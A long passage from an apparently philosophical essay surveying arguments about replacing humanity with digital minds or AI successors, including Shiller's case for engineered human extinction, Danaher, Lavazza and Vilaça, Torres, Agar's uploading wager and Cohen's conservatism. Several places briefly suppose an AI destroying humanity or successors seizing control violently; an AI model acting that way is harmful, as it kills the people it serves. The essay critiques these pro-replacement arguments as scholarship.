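Hendrycks also says that the discount for redundancy is not essential to his theory, but his argument against replacement by sheer numbers depends on it. Without the discount, each identical copy would have a connectedness of 1, and two copies in pain would score −20. The generic information carried by each of the million strangers would also count in full, so a large enough number of barely happy minds could outweigh the community.

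MacAskill's own proposal, the Saturation View, has a related difficulty. It holds that each further experience of a similar kind adds less value than the one before, and Forethought's paper applies this to bad experiences as well as good ones. MacAskill admits that the view's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

An obvious fix is to discount repeated happiness but count every pain in full. Kent's examples give this some support, since they all concern lives worth living. But suppose Alice's life contains 10 units of joy and 1 unit of pain. If the joy counts once and the pain counts every time, *N* copies are worth 10 − *N*, so an eleventh copy gives the collection a negative total value, even though every Alice is glad to be alive. Discounting whole lives instead avoids this result, because each copy's life is good overall, but then the pain in the extra copies again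 counts for nothing.

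## Shiller's argument for replacing humanity

Shulman and Bostrom wanted humans to keep a small share of the world's resources after digital minds arrived. Three years earlier, the philosopher Derek Shiller had proposed that we keep nothing, or almost nothing. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he argues that once people can create artificial creatures with much better lives than ours, we should let our species die out and leave the planet to them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. His argument runs as follows:

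1. We will be able to create artificial minds with every morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love and happiness.
2. We will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and prejudice, so artificial lives can be much better than human ones.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that keep humans alive would produce more well-being if artificial creatures had them.
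4. If we can make future generations much better off at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
5. Humanity can die out at a comparatively small cost to the people alive at the time.
6. So once such creatures are possible, we should arrange our own extinction and devote our resources to them.

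### Designing better lives

Shiller takes the first two premises for granted. In a footnote he argues for machine consciousness much as Chalmers does, from the idea that artificial neurons could do the work of natural ones. He accepts that it is "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know. This doubt matters because people who stepped aside for unconscious machines would have given up everything for nothing. We would lose little by waiting in comparison. If the successors might flourish for a million years, another century of research into whether machines feel anything would take up 0.01 per cent of that time.

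The second premise assumes that designers can choose their creatures' characters and that their choices will last. Shiller blames human vices on evolution, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy. But artificial creatures that copied themselves would also compete and evolve, as they do in Bostrom's scenarios, and a kind first generation could have ruthless descendants. Shiller thinks our reason for replacing ourselves is especially strong because every later generation would benefit, so his argument depends on the good traits persisting.

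One objection to the second premise is that flaws and obstacles give human lives their depth. Shiller agrees that a life where we always got what we wanted might be happy but meaningless. He replies that humans are very unlikely to have just the right amount of misery. Nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so they will appreciate being solvent later. If some imperfections improve a life, designers could include those and omit the rest. They could even create creatures who gamble, or who look for love and usually fail to find it.

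This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human flaws are valuable as a set. It works less well for struggles that matter to us partly because nobody arranged them. If a creature learned that an engineer had set her chances of failure for her own benefit, she might reasonably think less of her successes.

Another objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller answers that evolution did not make our bodies easy to repair, and that our characters come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one defect could cause others. Even perfected humans would need food, space and a great deal of farmland. However, he does not consider uploading. An upload would need no farmland, so if uploading preserves what matters in survival, people could join the successors instead of making way for them.

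### From avoiding harm to doing good

Shiller derives the Future Beneficence Principle from a duty most people accept. Suppose a government chooses cheap, dirty energy. Over a century, the policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so the people who later suffer from a hotter climate would not have existed without it. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Most people still think the policy is wrong, and Shiller concludes that we must not benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations, whoever they turn out to be.

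Shiller then argues that this duty not to harm comes with a duty to benefit. A critic could object that polluters do harm, whereas people who fail to create a better future only allow a worse one. Shiller doubts that this distinction matters in itself. He suspects it seems to matter because people who do harm often intend it, but neither duty concerns intentions.

A critic could also say that we must not lower anyone's well-being but need not raise it. But when our choice determines who will exist, no particular person's well-being goes up or down. We choose between one group with more well-being and a different group with less. To say that choosing the second group "lowers" well-being, we would have to know where the future was heading before we chose, and Shiller doubts that there is a clear answer to that when so much depends on us.

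His other argument is that most policies have both good and bad effects in the distant future, so if only the bad effects counted, we could hardly do anything. This proves less than he needs, because a benefit can make up for a harm even if we have no duty to produce the benefit. Many people think that the joys a child can expect make it acceptable to expose the child to pain, but that nobody has to create a child for the sake of those joys.

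The argument about raising and lowering is stronger, but the future still seems to have a default direction. People have always had children without a plan for the species and will probably continue unless someone persuades them to stop.

Shiller also appeals to procreative beneficence, the philosopher Julian Savulescu's 2001 principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Savulescu was thinking of medical choices, such as avoiding traits that would harm a child. Shiller thinks it is morally unimportant whether a child is made of silicon, and that the principle therefore favours artificial children once they would have better lives. But parents who select an embryo still raise a human child, and their choice does not end the species. Extending the argument from one family's choice to everyone's requires the broader principle in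 premise 4.

### Successors who never exist

On a person-affecting view, the fourth premise fails. If humanity carries on, the artificial creatures never exist, so their absence is not worse for anyone. Shiller replies that anyone who argues this way must also excuse the polluting government. He considers the idea that we owe little to future generations extreme and says few people hold it.

A less extreme way to reject the premise is to hold that we owe whoever comes after us a decent life, but not the best life that anyone could have. Suppose a decent life is at level 5. A policy that leaves future people at 3 is then wrong, even if they owe their existence to it. But if humans live at 8 and artificial creatures could live at 20, continuing with humans wrongs nobody. Many people would object to this position too, because it permits a policy that lowers future lives from 20 to 8 for a trivial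 gain now.

Contractualism leads to a similar result. On this theory, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons against extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can count only the last two. So they might have no objection to a painless decline, but they would also have no reason to bring one about, because creatures who never exist cannot reject anything.

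### A gradual decline in births

Shiller suggests that one generation could have only artificial children, or that each human generation could be much smaller than the one before. He does not want extinction imposed on people who oppose it, nor does he ask anybody to commit suicide. He leaves open whether we have a strict obligation to replace humanity. People may have a right to decide what kind of children to have, in which case those who kept having human children would do nothing wrong.

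If every couple had one child, the population would halve each generation. Eight billion people would fall to zero in 33 generations, or about 825 years. This slow decline would leave time to stop if the artificial creatures turned out to be cruel or unconscious. It would also free most of the resources early, since only 250 million people would be left after five generations.

Torres argues that people who know they belong to the final generations may suffer in ways that victims of an ordinary disaster do not, because they cannot console one another with the thought that life will go on. Shiller accepts that his argument depends on humanity ending "in relative comfort". He thinks the last humans need not despair because they would have their artificial offspring for company.

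A voluntary decline also probably wouldn't end in extinction. If 99 per cent of people stopped having children, but the other 80 million had three per couple and their descendants did the same, the population would pass eight billion again within 12 generations, or 300 years. Shiller asks us to "engineer" our extinction while letting everyone choose their own children, but we could do both only if almost everybody in every generation agreed with him.

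### Keeping a few humans

The last objection Shiller considers is that humans add to the world's diversity. We protect gorillas and blue whales even if their lives are less valuable than ours, so perhaps our successors should have humans around for the same reason. Shiller agrees that something of value would be lost if identical creatures filled the Earth, however happy they were. But he thinks designers could make artificial creatures much more varied than humans, who share a body plan and have similar goals. He adds that humans have been terrible for natural diversity, and that we could settle the artificial population on part of the Earth and return the rest to nature.

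That reply conflicts with one of his footnotes, where he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life too, which would end the suffering of wild animals and free more resources for artificial creatures. If he is right about that, there will be no wilderness to restore, and the gorillas will be eradicated along with the humans.

Shiller also doubts that it would be fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety, but he allows that we could keep a "token number" of humans in small communities. These humans would have worse lives than the artificial creatures around them, so his worry about fairness seems to apply to them. But their lives would still be worth living, and they would not exist without the policy, so it is hard to say who would have a complaint.

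This concession weakens the case for extinction more than Shiller suggests, because his premises support only a much smaller humanity, not its end. If a million people remained out of eight billion, each using as much as before, they would use one part in 8,000 of what humanity uses now. Removing them would increase the successors' resources by about 0.01 per cent. On the total view even that gain counts, but premise 4 applies only when we can make future generations much better off, and so small a gain would not do that.

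The case for keeping some humans would be stronger if humanity had value of its own, beyond the welfare of the people who would live. Fanciullo writes in *Why prevent human extinction?* that several theorists have recently argued that it does. Shiller answers that a small population would probably preserve whatever value a species has.

Shiller recognises that many readers will be more certain that his conclusion is false than that his premises are true. They can treat the argument as a reductio, which discredits assumptions by showing that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion. He names three assumptions they might give up: that we can create artificial minds and know that we have done so, that nothing of value in humans is irreplaceable, and that we owe a great deal to future generations. Nicholas Agar would reject the second. Shiller warns that rejecting the first does not settle the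 moral question, because later discoveries about minds might restore that assumption.

Shiller attributes much of the resistance to replacing humanity to bias in favour of our own kind. For support he cites Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002), which argues that from an impersonal standpoint it does not matter when humanity ends. But Lenman also thinks people have reasonable personal grounds for wanting successors who will remember them and their work, and that this wish can be part of a good life. Even if the timing does not matter impersonally, that gives us no reason to end humanity sooner.

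### Danaher's artificial offspring

A milder proposal starts from Lenman's personal reasons. Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that making artificial descendants could give our own lives more meaning. He relies on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy humanity 30 days after your death. Scheffler thinks many of your projects would lose their point. Few people would work on a cure for cancer, for example, if nobody would be alive to need it. In a second case, everyone becomes infertile and the species slowly dies out. Nobody dies early, yet Scheffler expects widespread despair, which suggests that we care about strangers who will live after us, not just our own families.

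Scheffler calls these later lives the collective afterlife. Danaher's argument has five steps:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to preserve what gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide one that sustains meaning.
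5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Danaher points out that artificial offspring could survive long journeys through space without food or oxygen, so they could outlast the Earth. They could work on our scientific and artistic projects without tiring. Women, who now carry most of the burden of reproduction, would not have to bear them. Artificial offspring also need not suffer from cold, hunger or inherited disease.

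They would have to care about the same sorts of things we do, however. Danaher wants their abilities to be within or slightly above the normal human range, because minds too different from ours might lose interest in what we started. Shiller sets no such limit, but the more his creatures differ from us in order to live better lives, the less they could contribute to the meaning of ours.

To test whether robots would be enough, Danaher repeats Scheffler's thought experiment with a next generation made up only of artificial beings who share our values. He thinks you would feel much the same disquiet if a meteor or computer virus wiped them out 30 days after your death. His only evidence is his own reaction, so readers who would feel less disquiet have a reason to doubt the fourth step. He would judge whether robots are conscious by how they behave, as we do with other people. But we also know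 that other people have brains like ours, and we would lack that evidence for a robot.

Danaher does not want people to stop having children, and his reasoning supports keeping both lines of descent. If biological humanity had an 80 per cent chance of lasting and artificial offspring had an independent chance of 70 per cent, the chance that at least one would last is

1 − (0.2 × 0.3) = 94 per cent

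Replacing humans would reduce the chance to 70 per cent. The chances would not be independent if the robots might attack us, and Danaher accepts this danger as a reason to proceed with care. He claims only that we have some reason to create such beings, one that other drawbacks could outweigh.

### Successors as insurance

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) want successors only if humanity cannot be saved. They imagine a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, that leaves time to prepare. They follow the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if there is no other life in the universe, everything of value in it may depend on life on Earth. Letting that value vanish would then be worse than passing on part of it.

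Their successors are humanoid robots. Some would learn to imitate a particular person by observing them, as a robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* studies a sick girl whose place she may have to take. Engineers would add the person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells. Like the imitating computer that Moravec proposed, such a robot would not be an upload. Other robots would have typical human traits without imitating anyone.

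Lavazza and Vilaça accept that the robots would probably not be conscious. They argue that the robots could still have some value, since they might behave morally, preserve human knowledge and restart life from chemicals, so that conscious beings could evolve again.

Not everybody could be replicated, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy and which traits to keep. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to exclude criminals and whether to prefer people with especially rich inner lives. The second criterion is odd because the robots may have no inner life. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that the world could agree, and suggest leaving the choice to a machine-learning algorithm, perhaps after a democratic vote. But somebody would have to choose the algorithm's goal and training examples, and people who disagree about which traits are best would probably disagree about those too. Lavazza and Vilaça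 admit that data and designers can introduce bias, but still expect a carefully supervised algorithm to do better than politics.

The philosopher Alexandre Erler compares the plan to an insurance policy in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024). He worries first that the money and effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. The plan might also fail when we needed it most, since an AI that had destroyed humanity could interfere with the robots. If the robots were strong enough to stop the AI, they could presumably have saved the humans.

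Erler's main doubt is about the policy's benefits. He considers that a person might survive as an unconscious robot, if survival requires only the right chain of memories and dispositions. But he thinks few of us would want to live extra years as something like sleepwalkers, even if we became brilliant pianists. He sees little value in a world where unconscious machines make endless progress in chess, science and culture and nobody is aware of it. He thinks the plan would be much more attractive if the successors were conscious, and concludes that its supporters should study how to engineer consciousness and test for it. If people themselves survived as conscious machines, he would call the extinction "benign", because the members of the species would outlive it.

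In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answered that people could try to prevent extinction and prepare successors at the same time. They do not see human imperfection as a reason to hasten humanity's end.

Another philosopher, Walter Glannon, asked whether value could emerge from such successors, and whether beings that always chose correctly would lack the human freedom to go wrong. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, reply that the robots would not be infallible. They would need some freedom to cope with a changed planet, and nobody could predict how they would develop. Lavazza and Vilaça agree with Glannon that an algorithm trained on human ideas could not guarantee successors much better than us. This is a more honest account of the plan, but it makes the plan less useful as insurance, because nobody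 can be sure that the robots would keep the values they were meant to save.

*Why I am not a successionist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, opposes replacement but accepts the insurance argument that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if extinction were nearly inevitable. It rejects choosing a successor for being "better" than us, the choice Shiller's thesis recommends.

### What is bad about extinction

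Torres sorts views on the ethics of extinction by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Imagine a disaster that kills more and more people over a week. Almost everyone agrees that it gets worse with each death. They disagree about what happens once the last person dies:

- **Equivalence views** hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. Being Extinct adds nothing, because nobody is left to suffer from it.
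- **Further-loss views** hold that Being Extinct makes things worse, because it prevents future happiness, art, science or other goods.
- **Pro-extinctionist views** hold that Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist. Most supporters still oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, would accept extinction only through people choosing not to have children.

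Kellis and Torres apply these categories to extinction without successors, and the verdicts can change if successors remain. The table assumes that humans die out peacefully and by choice, and that the successors are conscious and flourish.

| View | No successors | Flourishing successors |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further-loss, based on total well-being | An enormous loss | No loss, and perhaps a gain |
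| Further-loss, based on humanity's own value | A loss | Still a loss |
| Pro-extinctionist, based on suffering | Better than survival | Better only if the successors suffer less than humans would have |
| Pro-extinctionist, based on harm to nature | Better than survival | Depends on what the successors do to nature |

If the takeover were violent, the deaths and suffering would count against it on every view in the table. A total utilitarian might still judge the outcome good overall, but an equivalence theorist could not.

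Successors could prevent several of the losses that Torres lists. They could complete a scientific theory of the universe, and they could remember us, which would spare the dead what the philosopher Günther Anders called a "second death". Scheffler mourns the end of singing, friendship and jokes, which robots could continue if their versions were worth having. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that an AI civilisation could still flourish if AI wiped out humanity.

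Shiller is a pro-extinctionist about *Homo sapiens*, because he thinks the world would be better if artificial creatures replaced us. But his argument gives no reason to prefer an empty Earth, since all the benefit goes to the successors. On extinction in general, Lenman convinces him that an earlier end to humanity is not bad in itself. Torres notes that some further-loss views become pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only our species. Kellis and Torres also apply the term "pro-extinctionist" to technologists who publicly favour replacing us with machines soon. Torres mostly holds an equivalence view, which gives no reason either to object to a truly voluntary version of Shiller's plan or to carry it out.

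### Vilaça's reply to Torres

Torres mentions Lavazza and Vilaça's paper in a footnote and objects to the "digital eugenics" it explores. Vilaça (2026) responds with three complaints in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*. The first is that Torres accuses bioethicists and philosophers of neglecting the subject without reviewing what they have written. Vilaça found 259 results on Google Scholar for "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" together. This shows that Torres had more to read, but not that any of those works explains why extinction would be bad. Vilaça grants that some may be irrelevant.

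He also objects that Torres relies on an imaginary superintelligence. He and Agar have argued that such "charismatic" threats distract people from dangers better supported by evidence. This is a fair point about which risks deserve attention, but it hardly weakens the classification, which would work equally well for a plague or an asteroid. Vilaça adds that Torres never explains why these three positions are the main ones. They are the main ones because Being Extinct can make things worse, make them better or do neither, and each position corresponds to one of these possibilities.

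Vilaça's last complaint is about the word "eugenics". Torres has written elsewhere that digital eugenicists "want to do away with biology altogether", and Vilaça objects that he and Lavazza don't want this. He is right, since their robots would exist only because humanity was already doomed, and they describe human extinction as a loss. But they propose selecting which people and traits a future population should inherit, and they ask whether to leave out criminals. Critics can object to this selection without accusing them of wanting anyone to die out.

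## Agar's argument for staying human

Shiller argues for replacing humanity on the assumption that everything valuable in humans can be replaced. The philosopher Nicholas Agar rejects this assumption in *Humanity's End* (2010). He argues that people should not become posthumans or create them, even if posthumans would be cleverer, live longer and consider their own lives better than ours.

In an earlier book, Agar defended parents who want to enhance their children, and he still accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps people's abilities within or close to the present human range. He objects to radical enhancement, which would take them far beyond it. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, lists the benchmarks Agar uses: Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed, and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Genetic changes that let someone sprint like an elite athlete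 would be moderate, while changes that let them run like a cheetah would be radical.

### Values relative to a species

Agar calls his position species-relativism. It holds that experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value "may lack value for the members of another species". Danaher reconstructs the argument on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011):

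1. People should pursue policies that promote or honour human values, and avoid policies that might not.
2. What is valuable for one species may not be valuable for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of life have no value for humans.
5. So people should not pursue radical enhancement.

Bostrom used chimpanzees to suggest that we may be missing goods we cannot imagine. In a *Book Review* of *Humanity's End*, Jamie Bronstein uses them to support Agar's argument. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, yet few people would enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair or eating ants off a stick. Posthumans might find our friendships and music just as unappealing.

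Agar's best example is about parents. Most would be horrified to learn that they would soon be unable to protect their children, and he suspects they would be equally horrified to learn that they would soon stop caring about them. Radical enhancement might leave parents able to protect their children but no longer wanting to. The enhanced parents might feel content, but Agar thinks that gives parents no reason to choose enhancement now.

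Bostrom would answer that a posthuman good may already be a value for us if we would want it once we knew it well enough. But someone might have to become posthuman to know it that well, and the change itself might make them want it. Their wanting it would then be poor evidence that it was a value for them when they were human.

Blackford doubts that human values count so clearly against enhancement. Beyond a few basics, such as love of kin and concern for survival, people value very different things. Many resent ageing and the other limits of their bodies, so wanting to exceed human limits may itself be a human value. Agar accepts that people want longer lives and greater abilities, but fears that radical enhancement would satisfy these wishes and frustrate others.

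People also make choices that will change their values, such as having a child or joining the army. Blackford thinks such choices can be reasonable because people already value some openness to change. But someone thinking of having a child can watch other parents, whereas nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement. He therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancement and reviewing the results at every stage. Reviewers would notice a sudden loss of values more easily than a slow one, because they would already have changed slightly themselves.

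The third premise depends on what "human" means. Agar uses a common biological definition, which treats a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders. He expects radical enhancement to create barriers to reproduction. Blackford thinks this may not happen, and adds that Agar's argument relies little on the definition. Agar worries, for instance, that people with extremely long lives would lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love, which could happen even if they could still have children with everyone else.

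Uploads raise the opposite difficulty. An upload cannot breed with humans, so it is not human by Agar's definition, but it starts with a human's memories, loves and opinions. If shared values are what matter, a new upload that runs at human speed has as good a claim to share our values as the person it came from. Species-relativism then gives little reason to object to uploads who stay much as they were, though it does give a reason to worry that uploads might later edit their motives or merge with other minds.

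The first premise is also very demanding, since it rules out policies that only *might* fail to promote our values. Agar defends it with the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to take a risk. Danaher cites the philosopher Neil Manson, who points out that the principle leaves three things to be specified: how bad the damage must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what remedy should follow. If we set these loosely, the principle also rules out staying as we are, because a disaster might kill unenhanced humans that posthumans would have survived.

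### The wager against uploading

Agar's second argument is aimed at people who would gladly live as uploads. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) addresses the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that we will gradually replace our brains with faster electronic parts. Agar calls the argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who holds that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, an upload would talk just like the original person but have no conscious thoughts.

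| Choice | The upload is conscious and is you | The upload is not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Stay biological | You live a long, moderately enhanced life | You live the same life and escape death |
| Upload and destroy your brain | You live longer still, with far greater powers | You die, and a machine replaces you |

Agar's argument is modeled on Blaise Pascal's, which holds that it is rational to try to believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In his book, Agar suggested that any chance of death above zero would make uploading irrational. Neil Levy objected in *Searle's Wager* that too many ordinary actions carry such a chance. Agar conceded the point, as Danaher recounts in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014). The outcomes in the table are all finite, so their probabilities matter.

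Let *L* be the value of the biological life you would otherwise have, *G* the extra value you would get from a successful upload, and *p* the chance that uploading kills you. If death counts as zero, uploading is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × (L + G) > L, which means G > L × p / (1 − p)

| Chance of death | How large the gain must be, compared with the life at risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than 1/99 |
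| 10% | more than 1/9 |
| 20% | more than 1/4 |
| 50% | more than the whole of it |
| 90% | more than nine times as much |

Agar gives the example of someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think. Such a person could argue confidently for machine consciousness, but to justify uploading, the gain would have to exceed a quarter of what they would lose. Doubts about identity increase the gain required. If you are 90 per cent sure that your upload would be conscious, and 80 per cent sure that a conscious upload would be you, your chance of survival is 72 per cent, and the gain must exceed 39 per cent of what you would lose.

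Agar thinks nobody should put the risk close to zero. He argues that when people who are as well informed as you and have no ulterior motive disagree with you, you should take seriously that they may be right. He imagines an all-knowing being who will give you a small cash prize if your main philosophical beliefs are true and kill you if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he would not bet his life on it. Danaher objects that this only restates the wager. The small prize also makes the bet easy to refuse, whereas people who want to upload think the prize for uploading is enormous.

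Agar argues that the gain from uploading would seem modest to people who could already live very long lives. He relies on Aubrey de Grey, a researcher who predicts that medicine will eventually add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. People alive then could expect to live for a thousand years without uploading. Agar compares their choice to one between a one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the one-in-ten chance because $1 million would buy most of what they want. Similarly, he expects a long, healthy and moderately enhanced life to satisfy most of the desires of anyone able to upload.

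Diminishing returns may not be enough to make uploading irrational. Suppose a life of one year is worth nothing and each tenfold increase in length adds one point of value. A biological life of 1,000 years is then worth 3 points and an uploaded life of 10,000 years is worth 4. The extra 9,000 years add only a third to the value of the life, but uploading would still be rational unless the chance of death were above 25 per cent, and Agar's own figure is 20 per cent.

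To avoid this result, Agar has to show that the additional life would be worth even less, or would be bad. He suggests that a vastly expanded mind might lose its individuality or its concern for the people it now loves. The same worries underlie species-relativism, so the wager depends on that argument more than it first appears to.

Levy also objected that people who already live for centuries may take such long lives for granted and want much more, just as a billionaire is unimpressed by a million dollars. Agar replies that we cannot adopt their point of view in advance. But the wager is meant to show what would be rational for them, and they will already have that point of view.

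### People with little to lose

Someone dying of an incurable disease has much less to lose. For a patient with one year left, uploading with a 90 per cent chance of death would be worth trying if success added more than nine equally good years. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for such people, but he expects them to be rare because he thinks uploading is harder to achieve than radical life extension and will probably arrive later.

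Danaher finds this reply puzzling. A patient's choice depends on which treatments exist at the time, not on which technology we now expect to come first. If uploading is the only way to stay alive, an old forecast that medicine would get there first gives the patient no reason to refuse. Someone who could get a treatment that extended their life a little might sensibly wait for a better one, but not everybody would have that option.

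The most widely discussed plan for whole brain emulation starts with brains preserved after death. If the people whose brains were preserved could never be revived biologically, they would have nothing to lose by being uploaded, so *L* would be zero and any positive gain would justify the attempt. The wager is therefore weakest against the form of uploading that people alive today are most likely to use.

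The choice would be risky even for them, because it could lead to something worse than death, such as the torture of stolen copies that Hanson warned about. Agar's table leaves out such outcomes. A person whose brain is in storage would have to weigh them against the chance of a good life.

The wager is also an argument about self-interest. It gives a healthy person a reason not to upload, but no reason to object to engineers building AIs from scratch. Shiller's plan does not require anyone to upload. If everyone took Agar's advice, humanity could still have digital successors, but none of them would once have been human.

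### Cohen on keeping what exists

To oppose replacement by strangers, Agar's allies need a reason to keep humans even when something better could take their place. G. A. Cohen, a Marxist political philosopher, offered one, though he was not writing about digital minds. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. In a passage quoted by Philosophy, et cetera (2008), he acknowledges that conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value".

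Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing that don't depend on how much value it has. We can value it as the particular thing it is. Someone who loves an old oak would not fell it to make room for a finer one. We can also value a thing because of its relation to us, as we do a family photograph. He adds more briefly that we must accept some things as given and not try to control everything.

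If humanity is valuable in the first way, the prospect of better successors is not a sufficient reason to let it disappear. People who favour humans are usually accused of speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species. That charge has little force here, because Cohen's bias covers anything of value, including gorillas. The bias would also protect digital minds once they existed, so uploads could appeal to it if somebody wanted to replace them with better AIs.

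Cohen's bias towards existing value is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* observes. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes Cohen declining to say how far it should give way to other considerations. If existing value counts double and humanity is worth 100 points, we should keep humanity when its successors would be worth 150, but not when they would be worth 1,000. Shiller expects artificial lives to be much better than ours, and Shulman and Bostrom describe ways in which the difference could be enormous. So Cohen's bias may only mean that successors must be better than us by a wider margin to justify replacing us.

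A critic can also explain the bias without accepting that it is justified. Philosophy, et cetera grants that nobody wishes for even better relationships with completely different people, but suggests that love distorts our preferences in a way that is fortunate though not strictly rational. Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that we do have a reason to keep the things people are attached to, because losing them is painful. This would be a reason to preserve humanity while people attached to it are alive, but a weaker one if humanity declined slowly and each generation grew more attached to its artificial companions.

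Poems and proofs survive copying, so digital minds could inherit our culture and much of what Cohen wanted to keep. But people may not survive being uploaded. Someone who values a painting for itself would not accept a perfect replica in its place, and if Olson is right about identity, an upload is a replica. Cohen's bias would then count against destructive uploading. If the upload is instead the same person, uploading conserves that person and Cohen's bias gives no reason to object.

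In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) develop Cohen's remarks into an argument against changing ourselves. But keeping something valuable often requires changing it, as when a restorer repairs a damaged fresco. A treatment that stopped a person's memory from failing would preserve what their friends love in them. Cohen's conservative bias therefore counts against changes that remove valuable traits, and may favour changes that protect them.

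### Frick and Scheffler on humanity's survival

Everyone alive today will eventually die, so protecting existing people isn't enough to keep humanity going. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, compares humanity to a forest, which needs new trees to survive, unlike the Great Sphinx, which we can preserve without building another.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers two reasons to keep planting. The first is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. The second, which he defends, is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. The two reasons can support different choices. Suppose 100 billion people could live in a single century or over ten centuries, and their lives would be equally happy either way. The first reason favours neither option, because the total is the same. But someone who cherishes humanity wants it to last, and does not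 need it to be as numerous as possible. Digital minds could produce more well-being from our resources, but that therefore does not answer Frick's argument.

Frick's account of what makes humanity special better supports the case for digital successors. As Finneron-Burns quotes him, he lists complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history. Anything could have these capacities, so the list is not speciesist, and conscious uploads might qualify. Frick also imagines humans whose every generation starts with no knowledge of earlier ones. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Uploads who remembered their human grandparents might preserve more of it than those humans would.

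Finneron-Burns agrees that the survival of *Homo sapiens* is not enough for humanity to survive. She would say that humanity had ended if a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason, or if every human life became wretched. But she thinks human bodies are necessary too. In her view, if flourishing uploads replaced all of us, humanity would be extinct, and this would be no better than extinction without successors. She argues that we feel kinship with our own species, so it matters to us that humans are the ones who think and create. This is a good reason to prefer human heirs, but not to be indifferent between digital heirs and none.

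In the thought experiments that Danaher borrowed, Scheffler argues that many of the projects people care about would lose their point if nobody came after them. Whether uploads could restore that point depends on the project. Uploads could be a composer's listeners or a historian's readers, but a cancer researcher needs people with bodies, and so does anyone who hopes that a family line or a style of cooking will continue. These wishes are hardly speciesist, since they are as innocent as a musician's hope that the band will keep playing.

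Uploads that inherit our memories might still not carry on our values. Blackford discusses an exchange between Scheffler, who urges people to embrace mortality, and the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Kolodny considers the claim that no endless life could be shaped by human values, and asks why we should not "chafe" at being merely human. If Scheffler is right, uploads with backups might slowly stop caring about things that matter to us because our time is short. Uploads would not be immortal, since they can wear out or lose their data centre, but their attitude to death could still become very different from ours.

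### Williams and the charge of speciesism

According to Fjellstrom, the psychologist Richard Ryder first used the word "speciesism" in 1971 to describe discrimination against animals. The philosopher Peter Singer compares it to racism and sexism. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism for favouring humans over digital minds. Critics of speciesism argue that membership of a species, like skin colour, is not in itself a reason to treat anyone better.

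Bernard Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, rejects the comparison. He agrees that humans have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks nothing else is important to it either, because there is no cosmic point of view. When we put humans first, we need only mean that they are more important *to us*. If he is right, nobody can appeal to a cosmic scale of importance to show that the world would be better with cleverer successors in our place.

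He also thinks racism and the preference for humans work differently. Racists who were challenged to defend themselves had to invent further reasons, such as false claims about intelligence, but "It's a human being" needs no such support. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how rational they are. Singer thinks killing people is especially serious because they have capacities such as self-awareness. Williams asks why those capacities should matter when being human does not. If they matter because we value them, then being human matters for the same reason.

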